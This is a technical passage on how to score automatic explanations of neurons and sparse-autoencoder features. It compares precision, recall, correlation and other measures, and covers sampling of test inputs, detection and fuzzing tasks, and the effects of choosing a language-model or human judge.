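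## Telling explanations that are too broad from those that are too narrow

A simulation score can be low because an explanation covers too much or because it covers too little, and the score alone doesn't show which. To find out, a tester has to count false alarms and misses separately. Researchers combine these counts in many ways, and several common methods give a higher score to an explanation with 850 exceptions than to one with 50.

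The standard example is the neuron already mentioned, which fires on "stop" in phrases such as "don't stop". Bills and colleagues credit their teammate Leo Gao with finding it and with first noticing that explanations were too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a later OpenAI study, adds that the problem gets worse as autoencoders grow, because their features become sparser and more specific.

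### One neuron and two wrong explanations

Suppose a text has a million tokens, and 1,000 of them are "stop". A neuron fires on 150 of these, 100 after "don't" and 50 after "won't", and on no other tokens. The correct explanation is "stop after don't or won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

Every token falls into one of four groups. It is a hit (H) if the explanation applies and the neuron fires, a false alarm (A) if the explanation applies but the neuron is silent, and a miss (M) if the neuron fires but the explanation doesn't apply. For the remaining tokens (S), the neuron is silent and the explanation correctly doesn't apply.

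| Explanation | H | A | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The word stop" | 150 | 850 | 0 | 999,000 |
| "Stop after don't" | 100 | 0 | 50 | 999,850 |

Nine common measures can be computed from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | "The word stop" | "Stop after don't" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | H / (H + A) | Where the explanation applies, how often does the neuron fire? | 0.15 | 1 |
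| Recall | H / (H + M) | How much of the neuron's firing does the explanation cover? | 1 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 2H / (2H + A + M) | Are precision and recall both high? | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | H / (H + A + M) | Of the tokens where the explanation applies or the neuron fires, on what share do both happen? | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | (H + S) / (H + A + M + S) | On what share of all tokens is the prediction right? | 0.99915 | 0.99995 |
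| Balanced accuracy | ½ [H / (H + M) + S / (S + A)] | What is the average of the shares right on firing tokens and on silent tokens? | 0.9996 | 0.83 |
| AUC | P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻) | How often does the explanation fit a random firing token better than a random silent one? | 0.9996 | 0.83 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) Pᵢ | How high does precision stay as a looser cut-off brings in more of the firing? | 0.15 | 0.67 |
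| Correlation | (HS − AM) / √[(H + A)(H + M)(S + A)(S + M)] | How closely do the predicted and actual values move together? | 0.39 | 0.82 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), so it is low whenever either is low. It also equals 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank explanations in the same order. The last formula is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation applied to zeros and ones.

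AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is more useful when the prediction is graded. In its formula, c⁺ is the degree to which the explanation applies to a randomly chosen firing token, and c⁻ is the same for a silent one. AUPRC also uses degrees. To compute it, one loosens a strict cut-off step by step and records the recall Rᵢ and precision Pᵢ at each step. If a simulator predicts 0.9 for "stop" after "don't", 0.6 after "won't", 0.3 for any other "stop" and 0 for all other tokens, both areas are 1, because every firing token ranks above every silent one. Yes-or-no predictions have only one useful cut-off, so AUC equals balanced accuracy, and AUPRC is nearly precision times recall when firing is rare.

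### Why rare firing misleads some measures

The explanation "stop after don't" has far fewer exceptions than "the word stop", but "the word stop" scores higher on recall, balanced accuracy and AUC.

Recall is unaffected by false alarms because they don't appear in its formula. The explanation "every token" would also have a recall of 1. Balanced accuracy and AUC do count false alarms, but only as a share of the 999,850 silent tokens, and 850 false alarms are less than 0.1% of those. Each miss is one of only 150 firing tokens, so it takes about 6,700 false alarms to lower balanced accuracy as much as a single miss does. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes the same effect in anomaly detection. When negatives are plentiful, a large number of false positives raises the false-positive rate only slightly and hardly changes the AUC.

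Someone who wants to find every text on which the neuron might fire could reasonably mind misses more than false alarms, but hardly 6,700 times more. That ratio comes from how rarely the neuron fires, not from anyone's priorities. If one discards 998,000 of the tokens that aren't "stop", the balanced accuracy of "the word stop" falls from 0.9996 to 0.77, which is below the 0.83 of "stop after don't", even though the neuron and the explanations are the same. Precision, recall, F1 and IoU don't change, because their formulas don't include S.

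Accuracy puts the two explanations in the right order, but their scores differ by only 0.0008. It fails with a worse candidate, "the word xylophone". If that word never occurs in the text, the explanation has no false alarms and 150 misses, so its accuracy is 0.99985, higher than that of "the word stop". *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes the Matthews coefficient as particularly informative for imbalanced data like this, because it uses all four counts and avoids the overly optimistic results accuracy can give.

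Precision, unlike recall, does not fall when an explanation is too narrow. It is 1 for the correct explanation, for "stop after don't", and for any even narrower phrase that covers at least one hit and no false alarms. A tester who looked only at precision could keep narrowing an explanation without seeing its score drop.

### Two naming conventions

Precision and recall swap depending on whether a researcher treats the explanation as a predictor of the neuron or the neuron as a detector for a concept. For example, the "stop" neuron fires on 15% of "stop" tokens. That 0.15 is the explanation's precision if the explanation is the predictor, but the neuron's recall if the neuron is the detector. The formulas in the table treat the explanation as the predictor, as do Oikarinen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues.

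In a later paper, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, the same three researchers, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), switched to computing precision over the inputs on which the neuron fires, which is recall in the table's terms. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) uses a third name, "sensitivity", for how often a feature fires on newly generated texts similar to those that activate it. Statisticians use "sensitivity" as a synonym for recall, but this quantity is close to precision in the table. The safest way to read a published figure is to check the denominator. If it is the number of inputs that match the explanation, a low value means that the explanation is too broad, and if it is the number of inputs on which the neuron fires, a low value means that the explanation is too narrow.

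### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Most researchers who publish neuron explanations report one or two measures without justifying the choice. Oikarinen and colleagues set out to compare these measures. Their framework describes an evaluation by four choices: the measure, the source of the labels that say where the explanation applies, the unit of input (a token, a pixel or a whole image), and the test data. Since every measure is a function of the same two vectors, the activations and the labels, they could vary the measure and keep the other three choices fixed.

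The researchers devised two tests, both of which start from the labels of a correct explanation. The missing-labels test simulates an explanation that is too narrow by deleting each positive label with a probability of one half. The extra-labels test simulates one that is too broad by adding positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many. A sound measure's score should fall in both tests. The researchers rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and ignored falls of less than 0.001. To pass, a measure's score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

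For the "stop" neuron, the correct explanation has 150 positive labels and scores 1 on every metric. Deleting half of these labels lowers recall to 0.5 but leaves precision at 1. If 150 random positive labels are added instead, precision falls to 0.5 and recall stays at 1. F1 falls to 0.67 and correlation to 0.71 in both cases, so either measure detects both changes. Balanced accuracy falls to 0.75 in the first case but by less than 0.0001 in the second, which is too small to count as a drop.

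The researchers tried 18 measures on eight sets of real neurons. Six sets came from the hidden and final layers of image models, and two came from the output layers of GPT-2 models. They also simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly and fired on anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. The table gives the average results on real neurons for 11 of the measures. The last column comes from a separate experiment on neurons of known function, in which 1 is a perfect result.

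| Measure | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Known functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
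| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.09 |

Only the first five measures passed. Of the measures not in the table, the difference in average activation between inputs with and without the concept failed the missing-labels test, and two others gave inconclusive results. Even correlation failed the extra-labels test when the researchers computed it on top-and-random samples, so a good measure doesn't make up for badly chosen test inputs.

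Results on simulated neurons confirm that rare firing causes most of the failures. Adding extra labels clearly lowered even accuracy and AUC when a neuron fired on at least a tenth of the inputs, but the drop shrank towards zero as firing became rarer. For an ideal neuron that fires on a fraction γ of inputs, doubling the labels lowers accuracy by exactly γ and balanced accuracy by γ / (2(1 − γ)), whereas F1 falls by a third however small γ is. These failures therefore matter most for SAE features, which fire on very few tokens by design and are the units people now explain most often.

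Adding random noise to a correct explanation may not produce realistic errors, because a phrase that is too broad usually adds related inputs, as "animals" does for a neuron that fires on dogs. The researchers therefore repeated the tests on an image classifier, replacing the random labels with real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The same five measures passed again.

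F1 and IoU did worse than their averages on the final layer of one scene classifier, where their scores fell for only 57% of neurons in the missing-labels test. Correlation fell for 99%. Both F1 and IoU need a threshold for deciding when a neuron counts as firing, and a poor threshold may explain the result. The correct explanations for neurons in hidden layers were unknown, so the researchers treated the label with the highest IoU as correct, which may have favored IoU and F1 in those layers.

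### Neurons whose function is known

A measure that passes both tests reacts to obvious damage, but it may still fail to pick the best explanation from a long list. To test this, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose function is known from their place in the network. An image classifier's final layer has one neuron for each class, so the correct explanation of the "goldfish" neuron is "goldfish". Other neurons came from networks trained to recognise attributes of birds, and from the GPT-2 outputs that predict particular tokens.

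The researchers scored every neuron with every candidate explanation and checked whether the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. They summarised the ranking with AUPRC because nearly all the pairs are incorrect. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0. Over ten settings, correlation had the highest average, 0.88, followed by cosine similarity, AUPRC, and F1 with IoU.

The gaps between the leading measures are modest, and the detailed results are more informative than the averages. When the candidate explanations for an ImageNet classifier were its 1,000 classes, recall scored an almost perfect 0.999. When the researchers added 400 broader categories, such as one that might cover several breeds of dog, recall dropped to 0.08 because a broad category covers the inputs that make a neuron fire just as fully as the exact class does. Balanced accuracy fell to 0.75 and F1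 to 0.88, while correlation stayed at 0.94. Recall can therefore look like an excellent measure when a test includes no overly broad candidates.

AUPRC ranked first, ahead of correlation, in the three settings where the labels came from SigLIP, the image-and-text model that also serves as a simulator for vision neurons, instead of from human annotation. In one of these settings, AUPRC scored 0.87 and correlation scored 0.83. Three settings are too few to show that AUPRC is better in general. But explanations of hidden neurons nearly always depend on labels from a model, so the result is a reason to compute AUPRC when a simulator supplies graded predictions.

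Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that measures based on graded activations did somewhat better because they need no threshold. They acknowledge that final-layer neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones. A final-layer neuron trained to detect goldfish has a correct one-word explanation, which most hidden neurons probably lack, so the result may not carry over to polysemantic neurons.

Cosine similarity came second but has a serious flaw. Its formula is Σaᵢcᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² · Σcᵢ²), which is correlation without the step that subtracts the averages. Adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations therefore changes the score, even though the next layer of the network could cancel that constant out. Suppose the "stop" neuron outputs 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise. The correct explanation has a cosine similarity of 1. If every activation rises by 1, the correct explanation drops to 0.02,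 and the explanation "every token" scores 0.9999. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried this shift on the bird-attribute neurons, the known-function result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, and no other measure changed. ReLU neurons and SAE features are zero most of the time, so the flaw may matter little for them, but correlation avoids it and is no harder to compute.

The researchers describe passing their two tests as necessary for a reliable measure, but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passed both tests but would still be useless for a neuron with a high resting level. Correlation has weaknesses too. When the data are yes-or-no, it depends on the threshold for firing, and *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* notes that this can make it unstable when one class is extremely rare.

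### Which way real explanations err

There is less evidence about real explanations than about measures, partly because precision is hard to measure. To find the false alarms of the explanation "the word stop", a simulator has to read text in which the neuron is mostly silent, and only one token in 1,000 is relevant. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* calls this extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator. The researchers instead used word patterns with wildcards, which a program can check quickly. They improved on the method in *Neuron to Graph* (2023), an early study that reported precision, recall and F1 together. One SAE feature's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it was reliable but too narrow. Another had 0.06 and 0.05, so it was both too broad and too narrow, and in effect described something else.

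Huang and colleagues measured the precision and recall of English explanations for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's explanations did contain information about their neurons. But on average, about a third of the inputs that matched an explanation did not activate the neuron, and the explanation missed half of the inputs that activated it. F1 was almost unrelated to the simulation score within this group (a correlation of −0.1), though the group covers only the narrow range of scores from 0.8 to 1.

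Critics usually fault automatic explanations for being too broad, so it is surprising that recall was lower than precision. The set-up may explain some of the gap. Because the threshold was zero, the misses include weak activations that an explainer working from the strongest examples would never have seen. Precision was measured on sentences written by GPT-3.5, which may favour typical cases. The two averages therefore don't establish that the explanations were more often too narrow than too broad in ordinary text.

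A more recent result suggests that explanations tend to be too broad. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules for the tokens on which two SAE features both fire. For 37 pairs they classed as well described, the rule covered 73% of the tokens on which both features fired (recall), but both fired on only 41% of the tokens that matched the rule (precision). The researchers note that the language model over-generalises from the most striking tokens. They tested single tokens without surrounding text, so the figures don't cover features that depend on context.

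The direction of the error matters in practice. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-written text from SAE features. They kept only features whose descriptions predicted activation levels well enough, so that an auditor could understand a decision by reading the descriptions. They filtered the features by a single rank correlation between predicted and actual levels, which doesn't show whether a description is too broad or too narrow. An auditor who trusted an overly broad description would think the detector reacts to a common turn of phrase when it reacts only to a special case of it.

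### How much text the numbers need

Precision and recall are fractions, and each is only as reliable as its denominator is large. Yan and colleagues work out how far such a measure can stray from its true value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no more than

√[ln(2/δ) / (2n)],

where n is the number of inputs in the denominator and not the size of the whole dataset. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. In the million-token example, the precision of "the word stop" rests on 1,000 tokens, so the margin is 0.04. Its recall rests on the 150 firing tokens, and the margin is 0.11. To bring the margin for recall down to 0.05, a tester would need about 740 firing tokens, which means nearly five million tokens of random text.

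The formula assumes independent inputs, but tokens from the same passage aren't independent, so the true margins are probably wider. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy needed the least data of the measures compared. That is not a reason to use it, because even a precise estimate of accuracy can't distinguish a good explanation of a rare neuron from one that never applies.

Averaging precision and recall separately over many neurons can hide poor explanations. Suppose one neuron's explanation has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and another's has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1. Average precision and average recall are both 0.55, as they might be for two mediocre explanations, but each explanation has an F1 of only 0.18. *Neuron to Graph* avoids this problem by computing F1 for each neuron before averaging.

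### Which numbers to report together

Reports should always give precision and recall together, with the number of tokens used to calculate each and the threshold that defines firing. A reader can use the two to tell whether the exceptions are false alarms or misses, which no single measure shows. F1 is convenient for ranking many explanations, but it adds no information because anyone can calculate it from precision and recall.

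Correlation is a better third number. It is computed on the graded activations, so it reflects how strongly the neuron fires, which precision and recall ignore. It also came first in the comparison on neurons of known function. It should be computed on a representative sample of text or corrected for how the sample was drawn. For "the word stop", the report would give a precision of 0.15 on 1,000 matching tokens, a recall of 1 on 150 firing tokens, and a correlation of 0.39. An explanation with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.15 would have the same F1 and nearly the same correlation, but it would need to be broadened, whereas "the word stop" needs to be narrowed with an extra condition.

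## Choosing the test inputs and the judge

The explanation "the word stop" has a correlation of 0.39, over a million tokens of ordinary text, with a neuron that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". On ten short excerpts picked in the way that became standard in 2023, the same explanation can get a perfect score more than half the time. Only the inputs differ between the two tests, so they account for the whole difference in score. A judge also has to decide which inputs the explanation covers, and different judges can reach different answers.

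### Top-and-random sampling

The standard test mixes the excerpts that most strongly activate a neuron with random ones, five of each according to Huang and colleagues. Five random excerpts alone would be nearly useless. The "stop" neuron, for example, fires on 150 tokens in a million, so about 95% of the time it wouldn't fire in five random 64-token excerpts, and there would be no correlation to compute.

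Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for the mixture. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers everything it does, and the top excerpts let researchers test their method as if that problem were already solved. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the extra top excerpts as a way to reduce the variance of the scores with little compute.

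The drawback is that the test then contains very few false alarms. A test might use five excerpts in which the "stop" neuron fires once each and five random ones, which together contain 635 tokens besides the five firings. If the silent uses of "stop" are spread evenly through the text, the chance that none of them is among those tokens is (1 − 0.00085)^635, or about 58%, and "the word stop" then makes no errors. The narrower explanation "stop after don't" makes no errors only if all five firings come after "don't", which happens about 13% of the time. The explanation with 850 exceptions therefore gets a perfect score far more often than the one with 50.

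Huang and colleagues make the same point with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". If a share p of the texts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

1 − (1 − p)^5 ≈ 5p.

If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", 0.5% of tests will include such a text. In the other 99.5%, the explanation can score 1 even though the neuron does not activate on half of what the explanation covers. A tester would need about 3,000 random texts for a 95% chance of finding even one "2001". The real test is probably a little more sensitive than this calculation suggests, because the calculation leaves out the top texts and a passage that mentions 2000 may well mention 2001 too.

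Oikarinen and colleagues measured the effect with their extra-labels test, which roughly doubles the number of inputs an explanation covers and checks whether its score falls. When they computed correlation on uniformly sampled data, the score fell for 99.9% of real neurons and all simulated ones. On top-and-random samples, which combined 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations with 25 random ones, it fell for only 60% of real neurons and 44% of simulated ones. On these samples, correlation was also worse at identifying the right explanation of neurons with a known function. Its result dropped from 0.88 to 0.66, slightly below that of recall. The researchers attribute this to the many strong activations in the sample, which make correlation behave much like recall. Sample size must also play a part, since 25 random inputs seldom include any of the extra labels.

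Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used top-and-random scores in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* to argue that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are easier to interpret than the ordinary dimensions of a layer. The bias in these scores gets worse as firing gets rarer, so using them to compare sparse and dense units may favor the sparse ones.

### Inputs drawn from the explanation

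A tester can look for false alarms by generating text that fits the explanation instead of searching a corpus. In their audit of 300 high-scoring explanations, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write sentences to fit each explanation and looked for false alarms among them. They looked for misses among strings that made the neuron fire, taken from a large corpus. When an explanation concerned spelling, they used a program to decide which strings it covered, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters inside a token.

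With this design, about half of the sentences for "year 2000 and 2001" would contain "2001", so the explanation's precision would be 0.5. In the same way, the 300 real explanations could average a precision of only 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 despite simulation scores of at least 0.8. One explanation was "the word 'most' and words related to comparison", but its neuron fired in "most people" and not in "the most talented artist". A neuron for colour words responded to violet and pink but not to magenta.

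Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of score to top-and-random sampling. That is probably the main cause, though the audit's threshold of zero must also contribute.

The audit is also biased, because it gives every item on GPT-3.5's list equal weight, so "magenta" counts as much as the far more common "red". If a neuron fires only on the common colour words, precision could be low on the list and high in ordinary text. The list is better for testing whether the phrase means what it appears to mean, and ordinary text is better for estimating how often somebody who relies on the phrase will be wrong.

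Other researchers have tested explanations only on generated inputs. In 2024, EleutherAI asked a model to write ten texts for each of 300 explanations and counted how many activated the feature. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the texts did not activate it. The explanations may have lacked some crucial context, or the model may have written the texts badly. Atkinson and Feucht describe two earlier systems of this kind. SASC takes the average activation on generated texts, subtracts the average on unrelated texts, and reports the difference in standard deviations. MAIA, which explains vision neurons, has GPT-4 write seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images.

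Inputs generated from an explanation can't reveal its misses. Given the explanation "stop after don't", a model writes sentences containing "don't stop". The neuron fires on all of them, but the test never includes its firings on "stop" after "won't". Generated inputs can also hide false alarms if the model covers only part of a broad explanation. For example, when asked for sentences with "stop", it might write mostly "don't stop", on which the neuron does fire.

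Oikarinen and colleagues note that testers usually label the generated inputs as positive and everything in an existing dataset as negative, although some of the dataset also contains the concept. Measures that tolerate these missing positive labels, like the difference in average activation that SASC uses, also favour explanations that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated inputs to measure precision and existing data to measure recall, as Huang and colleagues did, or having another model label all the inputs.

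### Covering every level of activation

Top excerpts also leave out a neuron's ordinary firings. Paulo and colleagues instead ranked each feature's activating texts by strength and split them into ten groups of equal size. They took ten texts from each group and added 100 on which the feature was silent. Because the groups are the same size, the 100 activating texts match the feature's actual mix of strong and weak firings.

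The change exposed a weakness in explanations written from top examples. They were good at excluding texts that didn't activate the feature, but their accuracy dropped quickly on weaker activations. An explainer that received only the top examples of one feature described "the concept of a buffer". Given examples from the whole range, it also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the explanation's accuracy in judging whole texts rose from 0.74 to 0.93. A test of only top examples wouldn't have shown the difference.

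Showing the explainer a wider range of examples doesn't always help. For another feature, the top examples led to an explanation about food and leftovers with an accuracy of 0.89, while examples from the whole range led to a vague one about words near prepositions and articles, with an accuracy of 0.54. So it seems sensible to write candidate explanations from both kinds of sample and test all of them on the full range.

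These tests contain as many activating texts as silent ones, but ordinary text does not, so precision in the test says little about precision in use. If a feature fires in a share π of texts, and a judge accepts a share h of the activating texts and f of the silent ones, the precision in ordinary text is

πh / [πh + (1 − π)f].

Suppose h is 0.9 and f is 0.01. In the balanced test, precision is 0.99, and the 100 silent texts produce one false alarm. But if the feature fires in one text in 1,000, precision in ordinary text is only 0.08. A sample of 100 silent texts is too small to measure f accurately enough to estimate precision in ordinary text, since even finding no false alarms would be compatible with a rate of 1 or 2%.

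The corpus and the passage length affect which features a tester can examine. Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, in passages of 256 tokens. They used one SAE per layer, each with 131,000 features. On average, 15% of the features never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs, only 5% never fired. With a corpus closer to the training data, 1% never fired, even in the short passages. A feature that seems dead may therefore fire on longer passages or another kind of text.

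### Near misses

Random silent texts are easy to reject. Most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, and Paulo and colleagues note that the relevant token is unlikely to appear in the silent texts by chance. A tester then can't tell whether the feature fires on that token everywhere or only in a certain context, which is what the explanation "the word stop" gets wrong.

The remedy is to use texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the neuron. EleutherAI looked for them among texts that activated neighbouring features, meaning those whose directions in the autoencoder were close to that of the tested feature. Neighbouring features can fire on the same text, so a tester has to remove every text that also activates the original feature. EleutherAI acknowledged that its method did not do this thoroughly. For a neuron that responds to particular words, it is simpler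 to search the corpus for those words and keep the passages that don't activate the neuron. With 100 such passages for the "stop" neuron, the explanation "the word stop" produces 100 false alarms.

Near misses show what is wrong with a broad explanation but exaggerate how often it is wrong, because the tester has picked hard cases. They also don't show which activating texts the explanation fails to cover. EleutherAI suggests making near misses by altering activating texts, for example by replacing a key word with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature, or by rewriting the words around the key word. Asking a model to write near misses from scratch was less promising in 2024, when models were poor at producing text that almost contains a concept.

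### Separating test texts from explanation texts

The test must not reuse the texts the explainer worked from, wherever its inputs come from. If four of the five excerpts for the "stop" neuron happen to be from reports on boxing, the explainer might write "referees stopping a fight", which fits those excerpts well but nearly nothing else. Only new texts can expose the coincidence. Oikarinen and colleagues make this separation a general requirement to avoid overfitting, where an explanation captures accidental features of its sample.

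If a system writes 25 explanations and keeps the one that scores best on a set of excerpts, part of that score is probably due to luck on those excerpts. The final score should therefore come from a third set, separate from the excerpts used to write the explanations and those used to choose among them. Dividing the corpus by document is also safer than dividing it by excerpt, because two passages from one article share names, topic and style.

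Test texts should be new and should include some where the neuron fires weakly. If an explanation was written from the neuron's top excerpts, five new top excerpts will confirm it without testing whether it also fits the weaker firings.

### Detection and fuzzing

Covering more kinds of input requires more texts, and simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to predict an activation for every token. EleutherAI proposed two tasks in 2024 that take less compute, both of which treat the explanation as a yes-or-no classifier.

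In detection, the judge reads the explanation and some texts, and decides which texts activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 activating texts, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random non-activating ones. The judge, Llama-3 70B, received them in shuffled groups of five. It didn't have to find the token that activates the feature, so an explanation can score well even if it describes the right kind of passage but the wrong word in it.

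In fuzzing, every text activates the feature, and some of its tokens are marked. The judge decides whether the marked tokens are the ones the explanation describes. EleutherAI took seven texts from each tenth of the range, marked the activating tokens in five, and marked random tokens that did not activate the feature in the other two. Fuzzing tests whether the explanation identifies the right tokens, but it is a weak test of context, because an explanation that names the token but not its context can still score well. The judge may also sometimes spot the wrong marks without using the explanation.

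In both tasks, the right answer is yes for 50 of the 70 texts, so a judge that always answered yes would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy, on which such a judge scores 0.5. This mattered because in that first study fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples", even though the wrong marks were random.

Paulo and colleagues ran both tasks on a larger scale. Random explanations had a median accuracy of 0.51 on each task, while one set of real explanations had 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A feature that scores 0.55 is barely above the median for random explanations, although 0.55 would be a respectable simulation score. An SAE with random, untrained weights scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection.

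Detection and fuzzing can give very different scores for the same explanation. One feature had the explanation "verbs that link a subject to additional information", and it fired on phrases such as "is needed". The explanation scored 0.9 in fuzzing, because the judge recognised the marked verbs, but 0.43 in detection, because almost any passage contains a verb of that kind. It identifies the right kind of token but gives too little information about the context. Fuzzing and simulation scores can also differ. The explanation for a feature that fires on web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation, because the simulator had to predict which parts of each address would activate the feature. The low simulation score counts against this explanation only if someone needs to know the exact tokens.

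The table gives the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, at the prices Paulo and colleagues used, and how well the methods agree with simulation and with human ratings. One of the methods, embedding scoring, uses a small model to measure how similar each text is to the explanation. Agreement with simulation is based on 800 explanations, and agreement with human ratings is a rank correlation over 81 explanations.

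| Method | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | $31,500 to $219,100 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | about $50, with its own small model | n/a | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The lower simulation costs are for predicting all the tokens in one run, and the higher ones are for predicting them one at a time, as most closed models require. EleutherAI earlier estimated that simulation cost nearly 40 times as much as detection or fuzzing. Prices have changed since, but the ratios depend mostly on how many tokens each method uses.

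In the 2024 study, the average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated at 0.61 with simulation scores. EleutherAI called this a sanity check and did not treat simulation as the truth, which was wise because simulation scores depend on their samples. Fuzzing agrees with simulation more closely than detection does because both concern individual tokens. The human ratings are a more independent check. Raters had four options, ranging from "not related to the text" to an explanation that describes the activation, but none for an explanation that also fits many other texts. Agreement with these ratings is therefore little evidence that a method penalises broad explanations.

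The choice of judge matters more in simulation than in the simpler tasks, detection and fuzzing. For the same explanations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 70B, while the two models' detection and fuzzing scores had similar distributions. Smaller judges gave lower scores even on the simpler tasks. Scores from different judges are therefore not directly comparable. All of these models are at least two years old. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes in applying an explanation, but it would still need texts that can expose a wrong explanation.

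### Human judges

A study measures only recall if it shows human raters just a neuron's strongest inputs, because no other input can affect the score. For example, if a neuron fires only on cats and dogs, raters who see its top images will agree that "animals" fits every one.

To measure correlation instead, researchers need to know where the explanation applies across the whole dataset. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that this costs about $600 for one explanation of one neuron, with 50,000 images. Comparing several methods on a few hundred neurons would therefore be too expensive. A small random sample doesn't work either, because most concepts are too rare, as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of the same study. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 180 images would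 miss it about 84% of the time.

The researchers' solution is importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. Correlation is the average over all N images of the product āᵢc̄ᵢ, where āᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i and c̄ᵢ is the label for the concept, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Images with a large product, positive or negative, contribute most. The labels are unknown before the study, so SigLIP, the image-and-text model, supplies a rough guess ĉᵢ, rescaled in the same way. The chance of drawing image i is

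q(i) = 0.8 g(i) + 0.2 / N, with g(i) proportional to |āᵢĉᵢ|.

Each drawn image then gets a weight of 1 / (N q(i)). An image 20 times as likely to be drawn as in a uniform sample gets a weight of 1/20, so the estimate is the same on average as with uniform sampling. The term 0.2 / N gives every image some chance of selection, in case SigLIP is wrong, and caps each weight at 5.

Top-and-random sampling also favours informative inputs but leaves out the correction. Adding weights afterwards would remove much of the bias, but nearly all the weight would fall on the few random inputs, making the score very noisy. The SigLIP guess helps because it also makes sampling more likely to draw potential false alarms, which are images that match the phrase but don't activate the neuron.

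The other difficulty is that raters make mistakes. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, raters gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. If three raters with that error rate vote independently, the majority is wrong on about 13% of images. For a concept present in one image in 1,000, more than 130 images would be wrongly labeled as containing it for each one correctly labeled, which would ruin a correlation computed from those labels.

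Bayesian pooling takes the rarity of the concept into account. If k of m raters see the concept, each rater errs with probability η, and the prior probability that the concept is present is β, the label becomes

β(1 − η)^k η^(m−k) / [β(1 − η)^k η^(m−k) + (1 − β)η^k (1 − η)^(m−k)].

With β = 0.05 and η = 0.23, two votes out of three give a label of 0.15, where a majority vote would give 1. Three votes out of three give only 0.66. The prior can also come from SigLIP. If SigLIP gives an image a probability of 0.5, the same two votes give a label of 0.77.

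Importance sampling reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and pooling reduced the ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together they cut the cost for 1,000 explanations from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. Each explanation needed 180 images and three raters. The saving depends on the raters and the concepts. The 2025 version, which reported a measured error rate of 13% on five neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards, estimated a much larger saving.

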